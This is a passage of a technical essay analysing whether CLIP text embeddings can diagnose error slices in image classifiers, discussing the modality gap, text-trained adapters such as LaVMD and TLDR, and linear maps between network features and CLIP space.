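where b is a bias that depends only on the model, d is one that depends only on the context, and e is whatever is left for that particular model and context. Comparing two models on the same task removes d, while comparing two contexts within one model removes b.

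Suppose a model's text encoder handles captions so well that its text accuracy overstates its image accuracy by 20 points in every context. The model will look better than a rival with a stronger image encoder, and a user will choose the wrong one. But if the model scores 90% on sentences about gulls at sea and 70% on sentences about gulls in forests, both figures are 20 points too high, and forests are still the weaker context. Biases like this could largely explain the model-selection results without affecting a ranking of contexts.

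The context bias d does not cancel when contexts are compared, and the model-selection experiments provide almost no information about it. For example, bamboo may hide half of a gull in a photograph, while the sentence still names the bird. Text would then overestimate accuracy in bamboo equally for every model, which would not change the ranking of models but could hide an error slice. The remainder e affects comparisons between models and between contexts, and it includes any difference in the modality gap between contexts that changes the margin.

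DrML tested linear probes, whose weights are learned from photographs, so a sentence's score depends partly on the image encoder. Under Zohar and colleagues' procedure, two models with the same text encoder but different image encoders would get identical text scores, even if one of them couldn't recognise anything. The poor results are therefore weaker evidence against using text to test a probe than against using it to test a zero-shot classifier.

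Error slices could also be easier to find because they involve large differences in accuracy. On Waterbirds, accuracy ranged from 32% in the worst group to 100% in the best. Excluding unusually weak models, those that Kwon and colleagues compared differ by only about 5 points on an easy dataset of everyday objects and 9 on pets. But the size of the differences can't be the whole explanation, because the same models differ by nearly 60 points on house numbers. On that task, text classification could not rank a similar set of models in Ding and colleagues' tests, although class separation had a correlation of 0.38.

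Zohar and colleagues ran a small test that comes closer to comparing contexts than anything else in these papers. They tried to rank five versions of ImageNet, including sketches, artistic renditions and photographs chosen to be difficult, by how hard each was for a single CLIP model. The best text method compared a description of each dataset with a description of typical training data, and it put six of the ten pairs in the right order. Methods that used a sample of images ordered two to four pairs correctly.

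## Is the gap the same for every class and context?

Comparing contexts within one classifier cancels any bias that is the same in every context, but not differences between the contexts' modality gaps. Zhang and colleagues hold that the gap is close enough to constant that these differences don't matter. Yi and colleagues found that the gap differed from class to class, and corrected each class separately. For a linear classifier, whether this variation matters depends on how large it is in the directions that the classifier uses.

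### When a varying gap reorders contexts

Take a two-class classifier and let w be the first class's weights minus the second's. As before, the margin on a photograph x is the margin on its caption y plus the weights' response to the gap g:

w·x = w·y + w·g

Now average over all the pairs in one context c, such as waterbirds on lakes. Let M(c) be the average margin on photographs, T(c) the average margin on sentences, and g_c the average gap. Split g_c into the overall average gap ḡ and a deviation δ_c that belongs to this context. For two contexts A and B,

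M(A) − M(B) = T(A) − T(B) + w·(δ_A − δ_B)

The overall gap cancels, however large it is. The contexts switch order only if the last term has the opposite sign to the difference in text margins and a larger magnitude.

In the earlier example with three coordinates, the classifier had weights of 2 for the bird and 2.5 for the background. Sentences about waterbirds had a margin of 2.25 on water and −0.25 on land, a difference of 2.5. That order is safe to rely on, because reversing it would require the photographs to deviate from the sentences by a whole unit on the background coordinate, the full distance between water and land.

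If the gap differs between two similar lakes, it can change which one is harder to classify. Suppose their sentences have background coordinates of 0.48 and 0.52, which give margins of 2.2 and 2.3. If photographs of the second lake tend to be hazy and lie 0.06 lower on the background coordinate than its sentence, their margin is 2.15. The second lake is then harder to classify than the first, although its sentence had the higher margin.

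This swap would matter little to a tester, because the classifier gets both lakes right. A more harmful case is a context with a comfortable text margin of 0.5 and a response of −0.6. The average photograph in that context has a negative margin, but nobody checks the context because it ranks low on the list of suspected failures.

The direction of the deviation matters as much as its length. Training somewhat encourages a classifier to ignore the average gap, because that coordinate is nearly the same for every photograph, but it doesn't encourage the classifier to ignore a deviation along the background coordinate, which varies between photographs and which the classifier has learned to use.

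### Measurements for classes and single pairs

Zhang and colleagues report the length of the gap and its cosine with the average gap, both for classes and for single pairs. A gap of length L and cosine c has a component of length L·c along the average gap and one of length L√(1 − c²) at right angles to it. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they are calculated by applying these formulas to the reported averages.

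| Gap measured for | Length | Cosine with the average gap | Shared part | Leftover part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO classes | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet classes | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Single MS-COCO pairs | 1.18 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The shared part is the same in all three rows, which supports the claim that the gap has a large constant component. But even at a cosine of 0.94, the leftover is more than a third as long as the shared part, so the gap is less uniform than it may seem from the cosine.

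Whether leftovers of this size are harmful depends on their direction. The weights in the example have a combined length of about 3.2. Suppose a real classifier had weights of that length and two contexts each had a leftover of length 0.56, as ImageNet classes do. If the leftovers pointed in opposite directions along the weights, the responses would differ by 3.6, enough to reverse even land and water. If they pointed in random directions among CLIP's 512 dimensions, the responses would typically differ by about 0.11, which could affect the lakes but little else. The published lengths are compatible with either case.

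Class averages look more uniform than individual pairs partly because averaging cancels the peculiarities of individual photographs and captions. Classes in MS-COCO also share photographs. A photograph of a person on a horse beside a car counts towards all three classes, which pulls their averages together. Each ImageNet photograph has only one label, which may be why the leftover there is nearly twice as long. The ImageNet figure is probably the better guide for diagnosis because error slices, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, don't share photographs either.

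*Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, by a team that includes two of DrML's creators, reports an even more uniform gap. The team randomly divided MS-COCO image-caption pairs into groups of 100 and computed each group's average gap. The length of these average gaps had a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and their average cosine similarity with one another was 0.99. The team takes this as confirmation that the gap is a constant vector.

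The test was almost certain to give this result. If each pair has a shared part of length 0.83 and an unrelated remainder of length 0.84, averaging 100 pairs shrinks the remainder to about 0.08, and the expected cosine between two groups is 0.83² / (0.83² + 0.08²), or 0.99. Random groups all contain the same mixture of beaches, kitchens and streets, so their averages would be similar even if the gap differed greatly between settings. Grouping the pairs by setting would have tested whether it does.

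The same paper models the leftover as Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction, but its own figures don't fit that model well. The cosine between the leftovers of two pairs has a standard deviation of 0.10, whereas random directions in 512 dimensions would give 0.044. A standard deviation of 0.10 would be expected if the leftover were spread over about 100 dimensions. In the calculation above, this would raise the typical difference between two contexts' responses from 0.11 to about 0.25, and more if those dimensions are also the ones that separate the classes.

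Deviations that cancel in a context's average margin can still affect its accuracy. Suppose the margins of the photographs in two contexts follow bell curves with the same average, 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.25 in one context and 1 in the other, the classifier gets 98% of the photographs right in the first and 69% in the second. A single sentence gives one margin and no measure of this spread, so text can rank two contexts as equal when one of them is an error slice. Rewording the sentence isn't an adequate way to estimate the spread, which comes largely from the photographs.

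### A few dimensions drive the gap

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against treating the gap as a simple offset. The study analysed 98 encoders of this type, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP. On MS-COCO, it compared each embedding dimension's average over the photographs with its average over the captions. The two averages were nearly equal in most dimensions but far apart in a few, and two of those few were enough to separate all the photographs from all the captions.

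The dimensions that contribute most to the gap vary a great deal within one modality and hardly at all within the other. If captions vary along a dimension and photographs don't, the difference between a photograph and its caption varies as much as the captions do. These dimensions would then be among those where the gap is least constant.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Zhang and colleagues that the gap is at right angles to the spread of the embeddings. They measured the cosine between each photograph's deviation from the average photograph and the average gap, and found a mean of 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.06. But they used only photographs, so their check would miss a dimension in which only the captions vary. Training a probe on photographs should put little weight on such a dimension, but some may remain by accident, and it would then affect the probe's output differently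 for different sentences.

Schrodi and colleagues also tried to close the gap by zeroing embedding dimensions one at a time, starting with those where the image and text averages differed most, and rescaling the embeddings. Performance on matching images with captions fell sharply, then partly recovered as the gap kept closing. Shifting one modality's average onto the other's closed the gap and raised the average similarity between images and texts, but did not improve performance either.

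They attribute this to the two modalities arranging the classes differently. For each modality, they averaged the embeddings of each class and ranked the other classes by their distance from that average. They then calculated the share of pairs that appeared in opposite orders in the two rankings. For CLIP, this was 34% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and about 50% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and on three sets of 100 ImageNet classes. For SigLIP, it was about 50% on all of these datasets.

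A perfectly uniform gap would give 0%, because moving all the classes by the same vector leaves the distances between them unchanged. The result is therefore evidence against uniformity, but it seems too strong. Two unrelated lists would also disagree on 50% of pairs, and it is hard to believe that either of CLIP's encoders places a beagle no nearer to other dogs than to trucks. Most of the 99 classes in each list are distant ones in nearly arbitrary order, which would push the figure towards 50%, but probably not all the way. The way the team computed the distance may also have contributed. The share of disagreements among each class's five or ten nearest neighbours would be a better measure of the fine distinctions that a tester cares about.

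Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to captions containing less information than the photographs. They tested this by training models on the same images of digits with captions that mentioned more or fewer attributes, such as colour and thickness. If they are right, the gap probably varies by context, because a one-sentence caption leaves out more of some scenes than others. For example, "a gull on the sea" covers most of what many such photographs show, while "a gull in a harbour" omits the boats, the nets and the people.

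Other work suggests that a single vector is too simple to describe the gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* describes Levi and Gilboa's finding that images and texts lie on separate ellipsoidal shells, which reflect a different kind of uncertainty in each modality. If the shells differ in shape or orientation, no single shift can map one onto the other.

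### Corrections beyond mean-centring

Mean-centring the sentences does not change the order of contexts within a class. Correcting for a varying gap therefore requires either treating different inputs differently or changing the classifier.

*Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* changes the model by adding noise during training, which is meant to make it tolerate the leftover mismatch between a photograph and its caption. The paper argues that this mismatch arises because the contrastive loss falls almost to zero once a photograph's own caption beats the others by a sufficient margin, so contrastive training then does little to bring the pair closer. A lower temperature reduces the required margin and leaves more room for mismatch.

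They tested this by training a captioning model only on the embeddings of MS-COCO captions and then giving it photographs. They also did the reverse, training an image generator on photographs and then giving it text. The table reports CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, and FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones.

| Correction | Captioning (CIDEr, higher is better) | Image generation (FID, lower is better) |
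|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 29.8 |
| Mean-centring | 25.2 | 21.7 |
| Noise | 87.6 | 19.8 |
| Both | 93.3 | 19.6 |

In captioning, noise helped far more than centring. This suggests that the varying part of the gap can do more damage than the constant part, at least in a model that produces a whole sentence from an embedding. The result was different for sound with ImageBind, an encoder that places several kinds of data in one space. Centring scored slightly higher than noise on one measure of caption quality (21.4 against 20.6), and using both raised the score to 23.0.

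The technique is much less useful for diagnosis. Training with noise produces a different classifier from the one the tester wanted to examine, and adding noise to the probe texts instead barely changes their ranking. Noise that averages to zero doesn't change a linear classifier's average margin. It pulls the average probability towards 50%, but in the same way for every sentence, so a sentence with a higher margin still gets a higher score. Zohar and colleagues used noise to break ties between texts that the classifier gets entirely right, but it can't correct a context whose photographs all deviate in the same direction.

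*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* argues that shifting embeddings by the average gap often makes results worse because it alters their distribution arbitrarily. It proposes either rotating one modality's subspace onto the other's or projecting both onto the subspace they share, and proves that either method would align all pairs perfectly under its own model of the gap. Unlike a shift, both operations could change a ranking. But the projection removes any visual information that text doesn't share, and some of a classifier's mistakes may depend on that information.

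The class-by-class vectors of Yi and colleagues are the most direct correction, because they estimate part of δ_c. Nobody seems to have tried the same with contexts. For example, a tester might estimate the deviation for bamboo forest from captioned photographs of other forests.

### Retraining a last layer on text

TLDR, the method of Park and colleagues, tests more directly how trained weights respond to the gap. It repairs a classifier by retraining its last layer on sentences. Because the classifier need not be built on CLIP, the method first uses the classifier's training photographs to fit a linear map, with matrix W, from CLIP embeddings to the classifier's own features. Replacing a photograph with its caption changes the map's output by W⊤g, so TLDR requires W⊤g = 0 for the average gap.

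This has an exact solution. Let X contain the CLIP embeddings of the training photographs, one per row, let A = X⊤X + λI, where λ sets the penalty on large weights, and let V be the ordinary solution without the requirement. Then

W = V − A⁻¹g (g⊤A⁻¹g)⁻¹ g⊤V

Subtracting the second term from V cancels V's response to g. If we multiply both sides by g⊤, the right-hand side becomes g⊤V − g⊤V = 0.

To test the requirement, the team fitted the map on 5,000 pairs from MS-COCO and evaluated it on 5,000 others. Removing the average gap in this way cut the average distance per feature between a mapped caption and the network's features for the matching photograph from 0.87 to 0.56.

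However, the map's average response to the gap fell only from 1.25 to 0.88. Since the requirement cancels the response to the average gap, nearly all of the remaining 0.88 must come from differences between pairs. About 70% of the response therefore remains after a correction that assumes a uniform gap. The test was run without the penalty on large weights, which would have shrunk both figures, and it measured the response of a network's features rather than a classifier's margins. The result is still the clearest published sign that the differences between pairs affect directions that a vision model uses.

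On Waterbirds, Park and colleagues used a normalised squared distance to compare mapped embeddings with the network's own features for each photograph. The photograph's mapped CLIP embedding was 0.21 away from those features, and that of a caption made from the dataset's records was 0.35 away, while two photographs of the same class were 0.59 apart on average. They conclude that variation in the gap has only a minimal effect. That is reasonable for telling birds apart, but an average over all photographs can't show whether captions fit bamboo forests worse than lakes. The dataset records the place in each photograph, so they could have reported the distance for each place.

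The repair raised an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy from 72.2% to 92.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.6% to 85.4% on CelebA. On SpuCoAnimals, which links birds and dogs to four kinds of background, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 6.3% to 36.2%. The results were significantly worse without an estimate of the gap, but ten captioned photographs were enough for a good estimate on Waterbirds and CelebA.

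The small number of pairs needed doesn't show that the gap is uniform. Averaging ten pairs shrinks a leftover of 0.84 to about 0.27, so the estimate would already have a cosine of 0.95 with the true average. The number of pairs mattered less on SpuCoAnimals, which the team attributes to a heavy penalty that made all of the map's weights small.

Several other corrections did almost as well on Waterbirds. Adding the average gap to each text embedding gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.1%, and two versions with random noise gave 89.5% and 91.5%. Projecting the photographs' embeddings onto text embeddings gave 90.9% with texts built from the team's own word lists but only 77.1% with MS-COCO captions, so that method depends heavily on the choice of texts. The derivation would predict the similar results of the other corrections. The repair only has to teach the classifier to ignore the difference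 between land and water, which is large enough to remain detectable even when the gap varies considerably. TLDR doesn't attempt the harder test of ranking two lakes.

One of the team's design choices suggests that the gap may depend on the background. TLDR embeds the bird and the place separately and averages the results, rather than embedding "a photo of a gull in the forest", because the team found that this represented each better. If a full sentence understates the place, the embeddings of land and water photographs are further apart than those of the sentences describing them.

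In the three-coordinate example, shrinking the background coordinate from 0.5 to 0.3 in the sentences would reduce the text difference between water and land from 2.5 to 1.5. Water and land would stay in the same order, so even a gap that varies systematically doesn't necessarily change a ranking of places. But the sentence about a waterbird on land would have a margin of 0.25 instead of −0.25, so a tester who counted mistakes on text would miss the error slice.

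### The missing experiment

Measurements on other encoders mostly give the size of the gap. *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports an average gap of 0.80 to 0.82 for OpenCLIP, about the same as for CLIP. The gap was 0.49 to 0.57 for SLIP, which adds a loss that compares altered copies of the same image. Fine-tuning CLIP reduced the gap to 0.007 at a temperature of 1, but left it at 0.88 at a temperature of 0.01.

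The average gap can be near zero even when individual photographs are far from their captions, because large deviations in different directions can cancel. The fine-tuned model could still have such deviations. No study seems to have measured how uniform the gap is in SigLIP 2 or later encoders.

*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* contains the closest existing test of how the gap affects particular predictions. It moves image and text embeddings towards each other along the average gap, g, until their averages meet. For a zero-shot classifier, this raises the score of class c in proportion to −g·t_c, where t_c is the text embedding used as the class's weights. The classifier should therefore assign more photographs from other classes to classes with a large −g·t_c.

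Projecting the gap onto a classifier's weights can evidently predict which classes the errors go to. On ten datasets, the rank correlation between the projected value for a class and the number of photographs that switched from the right class to that class ranged from 0.59 to 0.84, with an average of 0.78. But the test applies one gap vector to every photograph, so it measures how differently the classes respond to the same gap. It doesn't show whether the gap itself differs between classes such as lake and forest.

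Researchers could settle this by computing the deviation δ_c for each context, projecting it onto a trained probe's weights, and comparing the result with the error in the text prediction. If the error is measured in average margins, the comparison is trivial because the derivation makes the two equal apart from a constant. Researchers should therefore measure the error in terms of accuracy or how far each context moves in the ranking. They should also estimate the deviation on half of the photographs and the accuracy on the other half, so that a few odd pictures can't produce a correlation by chance.

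NICO++ would suit this question well because it has about 145 real photographs for each combination of category and context, compared with 1.5 in the Waterbirds validation set.

The most useful number would be r, the spread of the text margins across contexts divided by the spread of the responses w·δ_c. If the margins and responses are independent and normally distributed, the text margins rank two randomly chosen contexts correctly with probability ½ + arctan(r)/π. This probability is 75% when r = 1 and about 90% when r = 3.

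DrML's correlations correspond to 70% to 75%. If the varying gap were the only source of mistakes, the responses would have to vary at least as much as the text margins. Measured accuracy on small slices is noisy and the spread of margins differs between contexts, so the true ratio is probably better. A tester who measured r on a given encoder could work out how far apart two text margins must be for their order to be likely to hold for photographs.

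## Does text diagnosis reach classifiers not built on CLIP?

Most image classifiers have no text encoder. A ResNet, for example, turns a photograph into a feature vector and scores the classes with a linear last layer, but its training doesn't tie those features to sentences. Testing it with text requires converting CLIP's text embeddings into vectors that resemble the network's own features. The conversion can also introduce errors, so a bad score for gulls in forests could come from the network, the modality gap or the converter.

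### Training an adapter to imitate the network

The method of Jiang and colleagues, LaVMD (Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger), has five steps.

1. Run photographs through both CLIP's image encoder and the network under test. For each photograph x, record CLIP's embedding c(x) and the network's features f(x), the numbers that enter its last layer. The photographs don't need labels.
2. Subtract the average image embedding from every c(x). Then train an adapter T, a small neural network, to make its output for each photograph as close as possible to f(x).
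3. Put the network's own last layer on top of the adapter. With CLIP's image encoder underneath, this gives a stand-in that should make the same mistakes as the network.
4. Replace the image encoder with the text encoder. Combine each candidate attribute with each class name in CLIP's 80 templates, centre the text embeddings, and pass them through the adapter and the last layer.
5. For each class and attribute, take the error rate on sentences that mention both and subtract the error rate on sentences that mention only the class. Rank the attributes by this rise in error.

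Suppose the stand-in misclassifies 8 of the 80 sentences about a waterbird (10%) and 52 of the 80 about a waterbird in a forest (65%). The score for "forest" is the difference between the two error rates, 0.55.

The tests used small ResNet-18 networks that had learned known spurious correlations. The Waterbirds network averaged 81.4% accuracy but 40.0% on its worst group, and the CelebA network averaged 95.7% but 35.6% on its worst group. On NICO++, accuracy was 86.7% in the usual contexts and 75.1% in the unusual ones.

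The diagnosis uses only sentences, but the adapter needs photographs, and Jiang and colleagues used the network's own training set. They found that on NICO++, captions of real photographs supplied better keywords for candidate attributes than a language model did, and they suggest captions for users who have access to images. Anyone who has trained an adapter has images, and a captioning model doesn't need labels either, so captions seem the better default. The language model is still useful for contexts that the photographs don't contain.

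### What the precision scores measure

LaVMD's precision at 10 came close to that of FACTS, which needs labelled photographs. But the classifier being tested affects this score only by influencing which keywords are chosen, because CLIP then picks the ten photographs that match each keyword.

Each Waterbirds class has one difficult context, so the Waterbirds score depends on 20 photographs. LaVMD's 0.95 means 19 of them were right, while random photographs would score 0.5. The comparison with FACTS is also inexact, because Jiang and colleagues copied its figures from the original paper, which tested a larger network, ResNet-50.

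A more serious problem is that randomly chosen keywords might score fairly well. The score of 0.56 on NICO++ matches the result for 200 language-model keywords, so the list presumably had 200. Only the best of the 36 flagged keywords counts for each difficult context. If five of the 200 keywords described a given context, 36 random keywords would include at least one of them 63% of the time. If the list had only 50 keywords, the 36 flagged ones would be most of it, and the score would be very weak evidence about the network. The paper doesn't report a score for random keywords, so it's unclear how much of the precision comes from the diagnosis.

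The team also tested what happens when counterexamples to the spurious correlation become rare in the Waterbirds validation set. Domino's precision fell from 1.0 to 0.95 when counterexamples made up 10% of the set, and to 0.75 when there were none. LaVMD's stayed at 0.95, as it had to, because LaVMD doesn't use the validation set to find errors. That is an advantage over methods that need examples of failures. Removing the counterexamples from the training set would have been a much harder test, because LaVMD's adapter learned from that set, where they make up about 5% of the photographs.

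### How closely the adapter imitates the network

Jiang and colleagues also compared the stand-in's accuracy with the network's accuracy on photographs. They took the absolute difference for each group, such as waterbirds on land, and averaged the differences. The table gives this mismatch in percentage points.

| Input and adapter | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, two hidden layers | 5.4 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
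| Text, one hidden layer | 5.2 | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| Text, one hidden layer, centred | 6.4 | 21.7 | 19.9 |
| Text, two hidden layers | 10.6 | 20.4 | 27.3 |
| Text, two hidden layers, centred | 11.3 | 3.6 | 21.2 |
| Text, linear map, centred | 40.3 | 29.3 | 64.8 |

The adapter imitates the network reasonably well on photographs. On NICO++, replacing the photographs with text raises the mismatch from 8.2 to 21.2 points, even with centring. Most of the error there therefore seems to come from the change of modality rather than from a failure to learn the network's features.

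With two hidden layers, centring cut the mismatch on CelebA from 20.4 to 3.6 points but slightly increased it on Waterbirds. With one hidden layer, it increased the mismatch on all three datasets. No single setting is best on every dataset, and a tester would need photographs with known classes and contexts to find the right one, which undermines the claim that the method needs no labelled images. A tester without labels could check how often the stand-in and the network agree on photographs, but this would not reveal errors that appear only with text.

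A mismatch this large also limits what we can conclude from the text scores. On NICO++, even the smallest text mismatch is 17.6 points, which is larger than the 11.6-point drop in the network's accuracy from usual to unusual contexts. The ranking could still be right if the text scores were off by a similar amount in every context, but the error rates would be unreliable.

The argument that a uniform gap can't reorder contexts would still hold for a linear adapter, but not for one with hidden layers. Units in those layers output zero below a threshold, so the same offset between photograph and sentence embeddings can have different effects in different parts of the embedding space.

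Suppose the margin is −u + 3·max(0, u), where u is one coordinate of the embedding. A sentence about a forest at u = −0.5 has a margin of 0.5, and one about the sea at u = 0.1 has a margin of 0.2, so the sea looks harder. If the matching photographs lie 0.5 higher on this coordinate, their margins are 0 for the forest and 1.2 for the sea, which reverses the order. Removing the uniform part of the gap is therefore more important here than for a linear probe, but the experiments show that centring doesn't reliably remove it.

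### Why a linear map failed here and works elsewhere

A linear adapter would avoid that problem, but it did badly in these tests, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that a linear map cannot align the two feature spaces. That conflicts with *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023), which found that linear maps work well between many pairs of networks.

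Their maps run in the opposite direction, from the network to CLIP. They choose a matrix W and a constant vector b to minimise the average of

‖W f(x) + b − c(x)‖²

over the ImageNet training photographs. The mapped features can then be compared with any text embedding, which turns an ordinary network into a zero-shot classifier. Transformers trained without any labels reached 85% accuracy on a 17-class task this way. The maps often explained more than 60% of the variation in the target features, and about a fifth of ImageNet's photographs was enough to fit one.

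Moayeri and colleagues also passed the last-layer vectors of three networks through such maps and had a language model describe each in one word. Human raters judged the word relevant to the class in 92% to 95% of cases, so a linear map can evidently preserve a lot of what a network has learned. But the zero-shot tests never use the network's own last layer, so they show that a network's features contain information about a concept, but not how the concept affects its predictions.

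The direction of the map could explain part of the conflict. Moayeri and colleagues found that mapping CLIP's text embeddings into another network's space, as LaVMD does, worked less well than mapping the network's features into CLIP's space. They suggest that CLIP's embeddings have too few dimensions to predict the larger feature vectors of most networks. That can't be the reason for LaVMD with ResNet-18, because LaVMD's version of CLIP has 1,024 dimensions and ResNet-18 has only 512 features.

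The teams also trained their networks differently. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, fitted a linear map from a ResNet-18 to CLIP that explained 79% of the variation on test photographs. Their network kept its general ImageNet features, and only its last layer was specific to the new task. Jiang and colleagues appear to have fine-tuned the whole network. A network that learns only to separate two classes may discard much of the other structure it shares with CLIP, leaving features that change abruptly near the class boundary.

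However, Park and colleagues used text to repair an ordinary Waterbirds network, and their method also relied on a linear map from CLIP. So a linear map can be useful in this direction and with this kind of training.

A failure in training the map seems more likely, because the mismatches look like those of a classifier that ignores its input. On Waterbirds, the linear map's mismatch was 40.3 points. A stand-in that called every sentence "landbird" would have a mismatch of 38 to 43 points, if the network did worst on waterbirds on land and classified at least 85% of waterbirds on water correctly. On CelebA, the linear map's mismatch was 29.3 points, the same as that of a different adapter that the team trained with another loss and tested on photographs. Labelling everything "dark hair" would give both the same mismatch. On NICO++, the linear map's mismatch was 64.8 points, close to what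 random guessing among the six classes would give.

The scale of the embeddings could have caused this. Moayeri and colleagues rescaled each network's features before fitting a map and call this step crucial. Jiang and colleagues don't mention rescaling. If their CLIP embeddings had length one, most of the 1,024 entries would have been tiny, and gradient descent could have learned the network's average features long before it learned how they vary. The last layer would then receive nearly the same vector for every input.

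Fitting the linear map exactly by least squares would avoid this, and testing it on photographs would help locate the failure. The paper reports neither, so its evidence against linear maps is weak.

### Checking a network against written rules

Mangal and colleagues use their linear map for a different kind of test. They write rules such as "if the network predicts truck, wheels must be stronger than ears", where the strength of a concept is the cosine between the mapped features and the concept's text embedding. For a feature vector w, a violation has to satisfy the following conditions:

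- Each entry of w lies within a range observed in real photographs.
- The last layer classifies w as a truck.
- The mapped vector Ww + b has a larger cosine with "ears" than with "wheels".

The length of the mapped vector appears on both sides of the last comparison, so it cancels, leaving only linear inequalities. A standard solver can then find a violation or prove that none exists within the chosen region, usually in seconds. This search covers far more possibilities than a list of probe texts, but a violating vector may not correspond to any possible photograph. The rules held only in small regions, and two of the 11 regions for trucks had no violations because each contained only one photograph. The proofs also assume the map is correct, so they can't show that "wheels" means the same thing in the network as in CLIP.

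One example from Mangal and colleagues is more encouraging for diagnosis. The ResNet classified a photograph of a plane as a ship, while CLIP classified it correctly. When they mapped the ResNet's features into CLIP's space, CLIP's zero-shot classifier also produced "ship". A tester would want this result because the map preserved the ResNet's mistake, though Mangal and colleagues present it as evidence that the two spaces are not faithfully aligned.

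*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map to describe the features behind individual predictions.

### Telling the network's faults from the adapter's

An adapter can work well without using the same information as the network. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu joined parts of different networks through a trained layer, a technique called model stitching. This worked even for networks with very different biases, and even when they stitched clustered random noise into a network trained on ImageNet. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such results to ordinary stitching's failure to account for which input changes each network ignores.

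LaVMD's adapter is more constrained than a layer trained only to produce correct labels, because it has to reproduce the network's features. But in 95% of the Waterbirds training photographs, the bird and the background indicate the same class. An adapter could imitate the network on nearly all of them by using CLIP's information about the bird where the network uses the background. The stand-in would then correctly classify a sentence about a gull in a forest, and the tester would miss the network's reliance on the background.

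The best evidence for LaVMD's adapter is that the text it adapts can be used to repair networks. When Jiang and colleagues retrained each network's last layer on adapted text, worst-group accuracy on photographs rose from 40.0% to 73.7% on Waterbirds and from 35.6% to 81.6% on CelebA, although average accuracy on CelebA fell by 10.3 points. On NICO++, accuracy in unusual contexts rose by only 2.6 points. These gains would be hard to explain if the adapted sentences had little to do with the network's features. As with DrML, however, a successful repair doesn't confirm the ranking of individual keywords. The team also used group accuracy to choose which version of each repaired network to keep.

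Planting a known fault is a more direct test. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) try to determine whether an error comes from a network's encoder or its last layer. They take photographs that the network misclassifies but CLIP classifies correctly, map the network's features into CLIP's space, and apply CLIP's zero-shot classifier. They attribute the error to the encoder if the resulting label is wrong and to the last layer if it is right.

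To check the method, Hu and colleagues randomised some of the network's weights. When they damaged weights throughout the encoder, the method attributed 91% of the errors to the encoder, and when they damaged the last layer, it attributed 98% to that layer. But when they damaged only one block of the encoder, it wrongly attributed 72% of the errors to the last layer. They don't say whether they fitted a new map for each damaged network. If they did, the new map may have compensated for the damage, and a tester using an adapter needs to rule out this kind of mistake.

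Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, map a photograph's features into CLIP's space, erase a concept such as "forest" there, map the result back, and check whether the network's own last layer changes its prediction. They look for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the prediction. This tests the effect on the network's decision, but it needs a photograph to start from, and every change passes through two maps.

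Canizales and colleagues checked the maps with concept detectors trained directly on each network's features. For ResNet-18, mapping the features to CLIP's space and back with nothing erased lowered the detector's score for "horns" from 0.77 to 0.65. When they erased horns, the score fell to 0.42. For VGG-19, an older and larger network, the mapping alone lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.44. It also raised the score for "wings" from almost zero to 0.33, so the maps had introduced a concept that the network's features barely contained. The researchers say that all their checks hold, but acknowledge that VGG-19 did much worse. Because the maps alone can change scores this much, a tester should always measure their effect on unaltered features before attributing any change to the erased concept.

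A good control for LaVMD would train two identical networks, one on the usual Waterbirds images and one on a version with birds and backgrounds balanced. It would fit an adapter to each network using the same photographs, then test both with the same probe texts. The text "forest" should sharply raise the error rate on waterbirds for the first network but not for the second. If it did so for both, the cause would probably be CLIP or the adapters. The LaVMD paper doesn't include this comparison.

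Someone with only one network can still test it without an adapter by running photographs of the suspected context through it. They have to repeat the check for each network, even for different weights of the same architecture, because BEE's firemen harmed one version of ResNet-50 far more than another.

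## Which errors can a sentence describe?

Running photographs through a network avoids both the modality gap and the adapter, and also tests the network on details that a probe text leaves out. "A photo of a gull in a forest" doesn't specify how large the gull is, which way it faces or whether a branch hides its beak. Even if CLIP's embedding of every sentence matched the average embedding of the corresponding photographs, text could reveal only errors that depend on something the sentence mentions.

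### What captions leave out

A photograph contains far more than its caption mentions, a mismatch that Schrodi and colleagues call information imbalance. In training, the image encoder has to produce an embedding that matches the caption without access to the caption. Any detail might be missing from the caption, so the average loss is lowest when the embedding mostly represents what captions usually mention. Captions mainly mention objects, so less of the embedding's capacity is left for attributes such as colour or size. The text encoder has an easier task because nearly everything in a caption is also in the picture.

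The team measures the resulting object bias as

½ × average over objects of (s⁺ − s⁻) − ½ × average over attributes of (s⁺ − s⁻)

For an object, s⁺ is the average cosine between two images that both show it, and s⁻ is the average cosine between an image that shows it and one that doesn't. Both are defined the same way for attributes. A positive bias means that sharing an object brings two images closer together than sharing an attribute does, and most of the 98 encoders in the study had one.

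Schrodi and colleagues argue that the cause is how likely a caption is to mention something the picture shows. The rarity of attribute words can't be the cause, because they are more common than object words in LAION-2B, a large web dataset that many of these encoders learned from. The team tested their explanation on images of digits that vary in five properties, such as colour. In one version, every word was equally common overall, but every caption named the digit, while each other property appeared in only 20% to 70% of captions. The image encoder's bias towards digits was 0.34 to 0.41, depending on the size of the embedding. When every caption gave every property, the bias fell to between 0.14 and 0.22. Since some bias remained, something besides the captions must also favour the digit. When another property replaced the digit as the one mentioned in every caption, the model became biased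 towards that property.

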